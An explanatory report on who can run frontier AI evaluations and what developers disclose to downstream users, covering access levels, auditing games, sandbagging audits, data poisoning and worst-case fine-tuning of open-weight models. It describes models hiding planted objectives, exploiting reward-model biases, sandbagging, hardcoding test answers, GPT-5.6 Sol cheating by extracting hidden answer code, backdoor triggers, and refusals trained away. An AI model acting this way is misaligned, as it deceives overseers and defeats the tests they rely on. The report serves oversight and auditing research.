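# Tests that only AI developers can run, and what developers must tell those who use their models

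## Who can test a model and who depends on the results

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model close to the best available at the time. Most are large language models, which take in text and often images, and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models, and far more organisations use them in products and services. Before and after release, the company that trained a model, and sometimes outside specialists, run tests, usually called evaluations, to learn what it can do, where it fails and whether its safeguards work. Some of these tests need material that never leaves the company, so everyone who uses the model, directly or through a product, relies on what the company publishes or passes on.

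The developer is the company that trains a model and controls its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A system builder integrates someone else's model into its own product. A deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, uses an AI system in its own work. A model's downstream actors are system builders, deployers and anyone who modifies the model without having trained it. Statutes have their own terms for these roles. EU law, for example, calls the developer a "provider" and the system builder a "downstream provider".

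### From the developer to the deployer

Suppose a developer trains a model and sells access to it through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. A software company writes standing instructions for the model (the system prompt), connects it to a store of documents and sells the result as a loan assistant. A bank buys the assistant to help its staff with loan applications.

The developer can see nearly everything about the model. It has the weights, the training data and the intermediate versions saved during training. It can make a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, to measure what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. It can read the raw chain of thought, the full text of the model's step-by-step reasoning, which developers often hide from customers or summarise for them. It also has test results, records of how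 people use the model and staff reports of things that went wrong.

The software company sees what it sends to the model and what comes back, plus its own instructions, code and logs. For everything else it relies on documents, chiefly the system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, capabilities and risks. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties compared with an earlier one, Claude Fable 5. The software company cannot inspect the test runs behind that finding. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes filters that reduce personal information in the training data and help keep out harmful content. That description is too general to show whether a particular collection of loan contracts was in the training set.

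The bank knows the least about the model. It may not know which model the assistant runs on, or that the model changed last month. But it knows the most about the model's effects, because it sees the assistant's answers, what its staff do with them and, a year or two later, which borrowers stopped paying.

### Kinds of access

The usual terms for a tester's level of access come from software security, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI. A tester with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs, but nothing in between. With grey-box access, the tester can also see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gave to each possible next word, or some of its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. With white-box access, the tester can see the whole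 computation, including the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change a chosen score.

Papers differ on where to draw the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, as white-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box, and reserves white-box for testers who can also change the formula that training optimises. It treats reading the chain of thought as black-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats it as grey-box. Stephen Casper is an author of all three papers, so these differences look more like unsettled vocabulary than a dispute between researchers. Charnock and colleagues'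 boundaries fit current practice best, because some developers already sell fine-tuning to customers who have no access to the model's gradients.

Training data and internal records need their own category of access. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an analysis of AI auditing, says white-box access typically excludes it. Casper and colleagues coined the term "outside-the-box" access to cover training data, documentation, source code and findings from internal tests. Charnock and colleagues' scale for how much training data a developer shares runs from a list of excluded topics to controlled queries of the dataset itself. The internal records that Brundage and colleagues list include system logs, monitoring dashboards, incident reports, accounts of computing use and interviews with staff.

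The depth of access a test needs is a poor guide to how closely the developer guards that access. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, ranked the information it holds in a description of its security practices. Results and login keys for public models are near the bottom. Above them are hidden chains of thought, unreleased models and models without their production safeguards. At the top are details of architecture and training, release dates and internal incidents. Testing a helpful-only model is technically black-box, since the tester only types prompts and reads replies, but outsiders cannot do it unless the developer grants them access.

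### What "only the developer can run it" means

The phrase covers three situations, which call for different remedies.

Some tests require data that exists only inside the company. Searching for leaked exam questions in a training set requires access to that set, and comparing last week's answers to real users with this week's requires the logs.

In others the obstacle is permission. The developer could give an outsider a key to a helpful-only model this afternoon, and some have done much the same. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. Permission can stretch to internal records too: METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined an Anthropic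 risk report that rests substantially on non-public test suites and internal monitoring. The line between missing material and missing permission also moves with technology. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider runs any computation on the model but cannot copy the weights. With that arrangement in place, a test of the weights becomes a question of whom the developer admits. (Charnock and colleagues go on to propose three standard levels of access.)

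In the remaining case, which is the easiest to overlook, anyone can run the test, but the result alone doesn't show what caused it. If a model fails a set of questions about dangerous pathogens, it may lack the knowledge, a filter may have blocked the answers, or the system prompt may have included an instruction to decline. These can look identical from outside. A high score can also be hard to interpret, because the questions may have appeared in the model's training data. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed AI researchers and found that sampling from a model was enough to run many evaluations of the time. But the researchers often lacked information about architecture and training. Without it, they could see that a model had an ability but struggled to work out why.

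METR's reports show that its verdicts can depend on information from the developer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" raised METR's confidence that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading. A few months later, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk step up from its predecessor, partly because there were no risk-critical changes to its architecture or training incentives, which METR could not have established through any number of API queries.

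All three situations turned up in a single evaluation in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave permission: it supplied a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. METR then tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds half the time. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and the estimate swung with the treatment of those attempts:

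| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So although METR ran the test itself, its interpretation depended on data from OpenAI. METR also wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine whether continued training was teaching models to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

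As a condition of access, OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

### Matching tests to access

Seven common tests need at least the access shown below. The access levels for tests on the model itself follow Charnock and colleagues. Live traffic corresponds to the system logs and monitoring tools in Brundage and colleagues' inventory.

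| Test | What it can show | Least access needed | If the weights are open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark through an API | Score on a fixed set of tasks | Black-box, public model | No change |
| Helpful-only capability test | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Black-box, but to a version the developer keeps private | Testers can train the refusals away themselves |
| Raw chain-of-thought review | Signs of cheating or deliberate underperformance | Black-box plus the unedited reasoning | Anyone who runs the model can read it |
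| Fine-tuning | Abilities that more training brings out | Grey-box | Any method, given enough computing power |
| Internal probes | Activation patterns that accompany, say, lying | Grey-box to read some activations; white-box to use gradients or alter the internals | Fully available |
| Training-data checks | Whether test questions or hazardous material went into training | The data, or controlled queries of it | No change unless the developer also publishes the data |
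| Comparison of live traffic | Whether answers to real users shift, for instance after an update | Logs of real use | Each host has only its own users' logs |

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has released for anyone to copy. Outsiders then need hardware and skill rather than permission to run the tests in the middle of the table. The list of evaluations on METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* reflects this. Of its 15 entries, 12 are labeled "Partnership", all of them for OpenAI or Anthropic models. The other three, labeled "No company involvement", are for models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families with mostly open weights.

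Releasing a model's weights hardly changes the bottom rows of the table. The download does not contain the training data, the developer's test results or its incident reports, so the problem of interpretation remains. Live traffic may even become harder to study, because it is spread across every company that hosts a copy. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The case for deep testing therefore rests largely on experiments with open models, and how well it applies to closed ones is partly a guess.

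### What only the deployer can test

The developer and the software company also depend on the bank, because they cannot measure how the loan assistant performs with the bank's mix of applicants, badly scanned payslips and loan officers who may not read past the first paragraph. The bank can measure this by running several hundred old applications through the assistant, comparing the answers with decisions it already knows to have been right or wrong, and repeating the test after each update.

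A good score on a developer's tests does not replace testing the model where it is used. Charnock and colleagues note that scaffolding, the software that feeds a model its prompts and tools, can change performance significantly even when the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the surrounding software and users' habits change. I know of no reason to think banks are exempt, but I am reasoning from how the systems fit together, and I can't tell from that how much a model's performance in a given workplace would differ from its test results.

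The bank cannot diagnose problems on its own. If errors double in March, the cause could be a new model version, an edit to the system prompt or a different group of applicants. Only the companies upstream can rule out the first two.

### Limitations, flaws, near misses and incidents

What passes between these parties is mostly news of four kinds.

- **Limitation:** a known condition under which a model performs badly or should not be used. The model misreads handwriting, and its documentation warns against using it on handwritten forms.
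- **Flaw:** a weakness in a model or its safeguards that can cause harm or that someone can exploit. Hidden text in an uploaded document can make the assistant reveal another applicant's details. Because an attacker can exploit this flaw, it is also a vulnerability.
- **Near miss:** an event that could have caused harm but did not. Such a document arrives, the assistant drafts an email containing a stranger's salary, and a clerk notices before sending it.
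- **Incident:** an event in which an AI system caused harm. The clerk is at lunch and the email goes out.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish mainly between conditions and events. A flaw is a condition and can remain in a system for years without consequence. An incident is an event, and they use the term for near misses as well as harm, though they found no agreed definition in the literature as of July 2025. The definition matters in practice because a duty to report only incidents that caused harm would not cover the email the clerk caught.

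Testers can find a condition, such as a flaw in a model, before it hurts anyone, but an event, such as an incident, happens only once the system is in use, so people nearby are better placed to notice it. Wei and Heim note, however, that someone can notice an incident without tracing it to a particular AI system. A clerk who deletes a strange draft may blame a software glitch, and the developer may never hear of it.

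## An experiment in finding a model's hidden objective

In March 2025 Anthropic planted a flaw in one of its own models and set four teams of researchers to find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published the results as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The experiment allows a comparison that is rare in debates about access, because three of the teams had the model's weights and training data and the fourth did not.

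### Planting the objective

When developers turn a language model into an assistant, they often use a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models have biases, so an assistant can learn to give answers that score well but serve the user poorly. Anthropic built a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose objective was to exploit these biases. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers made up about 52 biases for the model to exploit. For example, reward models supposedly favoured recipes with chocolate, and Python code with variable names in camelCase, which is not the usual Python style.

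Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, using the same three stages of training. The first stage used synthetic documents that described the biases as if researchers had discovered them. The second rewarded the model for acting on all but a few of the biases, which the researchers held back. In the third, an automated interrogator tried to get the model to reveal its objective, and training favoured replies that did not reveal it. This secrecy fitted the objective, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers acknowledging that flawed training may affect a model's behaviour.

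The biases held back tested what the model had learned. The rebuilt model exploited those too, although they had appeared only in the documents. This suggests it had learned a general aim of scoring well rather than separate habits.

### Who found it, and how

Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only API access and failed, despite what VentureBeat calls extensive efforts. United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives* confirms that this team had neither the training data nor access to the model's internals. Marks spoke of human teams spending "a few days" on such audits.

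Auditors found the synthetic documents using two techniques. One was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features, each of which ideally matches a recognisable concept. Auditors could see which features were active when the model behaved oddly, then look for training documents that activated the same features. The other was semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning rather than exact wording. United Nations University reports that the autoencoder sometimes succeeded where semantic search failed, and that in other cases semantic search did just as well.

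A third technique used only text. The model had been trained to keep its objective secret as the assistant, so researchers had it write the user's next message instead. Sometimes the simulated user would "just totally spill the beans", Marks told VentureBeat. According to the replication paper, this worked in 1.2% of samples from the original model, while having the model complete a third-person passage about "the assistant" worked in 11.4%. Both methods failed almost completely on the rebuilt model.

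If text alone could sometimes expose the objective, the fourth team may have failed partly because of the kind of API it had. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) classes having the model write the user's turn as a black-box method, but also calls it a non-standard API feature. A developer could enable it for a tester without revealing the model's weights.

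### The 2024 case for deeper access

Fourteen months before Anthropic's experiment, Casper and colleagues had argued that auditors need more than an API. At the time, the voluntary outside audits of leading models that the public knew about had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. The paper matched tests to the access they require:

| What the auditor has | Tests this makes possible |
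|---|---|
| Queries only | Standard test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks developed on another model, automated searches that need no gradients |
| Output probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| Gradients, activations and weights | Gradient-based attacks, attacks on the model's internal representations, interpretability work |
| Permission to fine-tune | Searches for harmful abilities that lie dormant |
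| Training data, code and documents | Checks of the data, reviews of the developer's methods, tests aimed at gaps in the developer's own |

Much of the argument rests on the fact that an auditor can use a finite number of queries to show that a failure exists, but not to show that there are none. Examining the model's internals might support that second conclusion. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can collect examples and look for a pattern. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a classifier on the model's activations to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the classifier can't, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and so can't tailor its answers to it.

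Casper and colleagues gave more practical reasons for access to training data. They cited audits of widely used datasets that had found hateful and sexual material, some of it related to child abuse, which earlier checks had missed. They also wanted the data to investigate copyright questions and deliberate tampering. They argued that documents show auditors where a developer took shortcuts and which tests it has already run.

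The paper acknowledged that interpretability methods were imperfect and that some black-box attacks on language models were already competitive. Later in 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argued that black-box access is the minimum auditors need, because queries work on any model, whatever its design, and the results show how the system behaves in practice. The paper left open when auditors need more access, which experiments can test.

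### What four teams and one model can support

One example is enough to show that black-box auditors can miss something important, and Anthropic's experiment provides one. But the experiment is not enough to show that deeper access makes auditors more successful. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the failing team was the one with only an API.

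The result also can't show whether the weights or the data mattered, or both, because each team had either both or neither. Even the interpretability work used the data, because the researchers had trained the original sparse autoencoder on the synthetic documents. Sheshadri and colleagues tried an off-the-shelf autoencoder on the rebuilt model and found one feature that was active across many of the biases. But they didn't run an auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

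The training data was also unusually revealing because it contained documents that described the biases in plain English. An auditor who found them had most of the answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the earlier tools worked by tracing odd behaviour back to that data. In a real case, the relevant data might be extremely rare, or the behaviour might not come from any particular data.

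### Repeating the experiment with AI auditors

A human team can attempt the puzzle only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that investigated the same model by chatting with it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Both interpretability and semantic search were key to success. The researchers had used this same puzzle while developing the agent, so these rates may overstate its ability.

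The 2026 work tested auditing with access to the model's weights but not to the training data that had implanted the objective. The auditing agents used a natural language autoencoder, in which one copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores. With this tool, the agents found the objective 12% to 15% of the time. Without it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability methods.

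So on this model the older white-box tools achieved very little without the data. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the three successful teams in 2025 owed much of their success to the data. The results also mean that white-box access can now be useful by itself, at least with the newest tool.

The descriptions are not always true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that the descriptions tend to get the theme right but can get the details wrong. If a text is about a dynasty, for instance, a description might name a king the text never mentions. More training does not reliably fix this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that performance on all their tests improved early in training, but that extended training could worsen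 some auditing results.

These success rates affect how much assurance an audit that finds nothing can give. Marks told VentureBeat that Anthropic would like to give a new model to the best goal-finders it knows and take some assurance if they find nothing. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will all miss a real hidden objective 74% of the time. At 13% per attempt, all ten will miss it 25% of the time.

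### When black-box tools did better

The broadest comparison so far, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), favours black-box tools. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The models differed in how the behaviour was planted and how they were trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

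| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus the model's continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus answers whose opening words the tester supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a white-box method that pushes activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three successful black-box methods, a helper model wrote a wide variety of prompts. Without the helper, they did no better than chat alone. Much of the gain therefore came from trying a wider variety of prompts, which takes computing time but requires no further access to the model.

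The white-box tools helped on some models. For models that had learned the planted behaviour from synthetic documents and received the weaker form of secrecy training, the success rate averaged 46.9% with white-box tools and 40.2% with chat alone. With stronger secrecy training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points. Across all tools, the models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on example conversations. Anthropic's 2025 model had also learned about its biases from documents, so it may have been a relatively easy target.

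The investigator was part of the problem. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A human expert might have followed up on the clue. *AuditBench* also did not let the investigator search the training data, so the benchmark can't show whether that access is worth having.

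Cywiński and colleagues reached a similar result with models trained to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. White-box tools consistently helped the auditor, but black-box techniques did best in all three settings. *Pando* (2026) compared the two approaches on models that used hidden decision rules and varied whether the models explained their decisions truthfully. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model matched or beat every white-box method. White-box access helped more when explanations were missing or false, although most of the methods still failed.

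The test models themselves may have skewed some of these comparisons. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that the models released with *Pando* had been trained in a way that damaged their ordinary conversation and reasoning. They retrained 80 of these models by another method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more useful the logit lens tended to become. The logit lens is a common white-box tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they point towards. The bias can also favour white-box auditors, because training on synthetic documents can leave traces in the activations that make their job unrealistically easy.

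This weakens any assumption that an auditor with the weights will find more than an auditor with a good API and a large budget for queries. It doesn't overturn Casper and colleagues' argument that auditors should have white-box tools in addition to black-box ones.

### Hidden abilities and false alarms

Every model in Anthropic's 2025 experiment had a hidden objective, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, included normal models in an exercise on sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its true ability on a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that one team prepared five models and another tried to identify which were sandbagging. Using prompts, transcripts and probes of the models' activations, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the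 two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three normal models.

The auditors did somewhat better when they were allowed to train the models, getting two of the five right. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbaggers' full performance every time. This supports the 2024 case for letting auditors fine-tune, at least to measure ability. Fine-tuning was less reliable for detecting sandbagging, because models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of auditors and ten models, including those in a trial round, are too few to estimate success rates.

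Auditors have done better with models that were not trained to hide their objectives. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit process on models trained to sabotage the company openly. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared both benign models.

### Why some checks need the training data

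Backdoors, a different kind of hidden behaviour, are the strongest reason for wanting the data. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in the input. Someone can plant one by slipping documents into the training data, much of which comes from the public web. In October 2025 researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) measured how many documents this takes.

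In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poison samples were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, while 100 were not. The number needed hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

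The backdoored models behaved normally without the trigger. A bank could run several hundred old loan applications through an assistant built on such a model and see nothing wrong. An auditor with unlimited queries could also miss the backdoor if they never tried the trigger phrase. The training data contains the evidence, but it could be hard to find because the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, or about one token (a word or piece of a word) in 600,000. Souly and colleagues did not test whether auditors could find them. Their largest models were also small by frontier standards, and producing gibberish is a far simpler behaviour than pursuing a hidden objective.

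Training data can also explain faults that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to read the model's activations, and the readings suggested that the model was treating these users as non-native English speakers. This led them to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. A customer could have reported the Russian answers, but only Anthropic could trace them to the training data.

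Outside evaluators can rarely make such checks. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no frontier company appeared to have disclosed training data beyond the lowest of their three access levels.

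## Worst-case fine-tuning of OpenAI's open-weight models

The auditors in those experiments were looking for something already in the model. In August 2025, OpenAI was about to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and it wanted to know what other people could turn the models into. Once the weights were public, OpenAI would have no way to add safeguards or withdraw access. So OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as it could, then tested the result.

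### Lower and upper bounds

The best score anyone has obtained from a model is only a lower bound on what it can do. A model that answers 30 of 100 hard biology questions might answer more with better prompts, better tools or more training. No tester can try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A model may also deliberately underperform on a test.

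Before a release, a developer would rather have an upper bound on what anyone could get the model to do. No test gives this bound directly, but fine-tuning can estimate it if the tester trains the model at least as well as the most capable person likely to misuse it. Che and colleagues compare this to engineering, where a building must withstand loads several times greater than it should ever carry.

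Developers of open-weight models had often skipped this step. In OpenAI's account of its experiment, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note that recent releases such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 came with figures on how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Those figures describe the version the developer released, and a determined user can train the refusals away. By 2025 people had published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

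### What OpenAI did

OpenAI wanted to know whether someone could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and whether releasing the model would advance what open models could already do. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI tested biology and cybersecurity but not the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because the model was far from High there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

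The imagined attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch, which had taken OpenAI 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI played this attacker using its internal system for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for giving desired answers. One round of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while preserving its general abilities. Further training aimed to improve one version at biology and another at cybersecurity, with access to tools such as a web browser. OpenAI published only an outline of the method and did not release the resulting models.

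The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The team also compared the biology version with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The expert scores below come from people with doctorates in relevant fields.

| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss-120b after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
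| Multiple-choice questions on hard-to-find practical knowledge | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |

The first row shows how misleading an ordinary test can be. The released version of gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, but it beat the experts once it stopped refusing. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser.

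SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528.

In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved very little. On professional-level hacking challenges, the fine-tuned model's score was within the margin of error of the original's, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts it three percentage points below o3. In five simulated networks, where the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, no model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. It failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

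### How far the results go

These results support OpenAI's claim about the open-weight frontier better than its claim about the worst case. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. The team had not fine-tuned those models, so the comparison probably exaggerated any lead gpt-oss had.

The answer also depended on timing. SecureBio's assessment found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead of DeepSeek's model, but it didn't cover Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which came out partway through the work. OpenAI's own follow-up found both competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. A developer that releases a model a few weeks after its rivals can truthfully report a small added risk, and so can the next developer. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could bring open models to High without any single large step, and say developers should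 also consider absolute risk.

The "worst case" was the worst that OpenAI managed to produce, so it may understate the absolute risk. OpenAI acknowledged that its training data was fairly small and patchy, that its tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI's model card says the hacking scores are likely lower bounds.

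### The outside review and the release

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22, and described its part in the review two months later (METR, 2025). It had seen an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on an older model that OpenAI had fine-tuned in the same way. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

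The review improved the experiment. After METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test overestimated performance, so it fixed the test and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training data on spotting errors in laboratory procedures. METR considered ProtocolQA especially important because o3 had already beaten the expert scores in OpenAI's other three biology evaluations. A model that also passed ProtocolQA might have counted as High.

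OpenAI has not published its criteria, so whether this would have counted is unclear. When METR pressed the point, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR also needed OpenAI's approval for its post, as it later did for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's discussion of the criteria originally mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper, but OpenAI had METR remove this, saying that drafts are confidential. METR said its conclusions did not change.

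OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI released both models on 5 August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release them. Outsiders can compare the models' scores with o3's, but not check how far either model was from the High threshold.

That distance has probably shrunk for newer open models. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well models withstand this kind of modification, notes that leading developers of closed models have warned that their models may be crossing dangerous-capability thresholds, and puts the best open-weight models only several months behind them.

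### Tampering with 74 smaller models

Che and colleagues tested many more models than OpenAI's study, which covered only one. All were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers used eight "unlearning" methods to train 65 of them. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. Another nine models came from earlier projects, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests robustly and one to comply.

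The researchers attacked these models in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the input. The other six were tampering attacks, which alter a model's weights or activations, including several kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
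| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| After representation rerouting, the best unlearning method overall | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| After Erasure of Language Memory, a close second | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| After Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who could only type prompts into the second model would see scores close to guessing and conclude that the knowledge was gone. Tampering brought nearly all of it back. Fine-tuning could undo the leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps, which suggests they had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. The method in the last row resisted tampering better, but it damaged the model's ability to write fluent text.

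The researchers also compared tampering with prompt-only attacks, which matters for closed models. On 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning brought back at least as much knowledge as the best prompt-only attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. So a developer that fine-tunes its own model will usually get a cautious estimate of what a clever prompt might extract, though the exceptions mean the estimate is not a true upper bound.

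Tampering results were less useful for predicting exactly how well the most successful input attack would do on each model. When the researchers added them to predictions based on other input attacks, the correlation between prediction and outcome rose only from 0.77 to 0.83. On the nine refusal models, fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation. All 74 models were small and from one family, so a frontier model may behave differently.

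Together, the two studies suggest that fine-tuning reveals the most when earlier training has suppressed an ability. The unlearned models still had their biology knowledge, and gpt-oss had been refusing questions it could answer. Fine-tuning barely changed gpt-oss's hacking scores because the model lacked the skill.

### Who can run these tests in 2026

Anyone may fine-tune an open-weight model, and gpt-oss-120b is small enough to run on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so many people could remove its refusals. Repeating OpenAI's experiment would be much harder, because it used the company's own training system and some private datasets, and assumed a budget of over a million dollars. A university group with fewer resources would probably get a lower score, and it couldn't tell whether the model or the group's training had limited the result.

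Outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only through a service that the developer controls. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that many developers say they monitor customers' activity, restrict modifications and forbid attempts to get around safety features. A worst-case test is such an attempt, so a tester who follows the rules needs the developer's permission. These controls may not stop someone who tests without permission. The paper cites researchers who covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service until it acted on harmful instructions.

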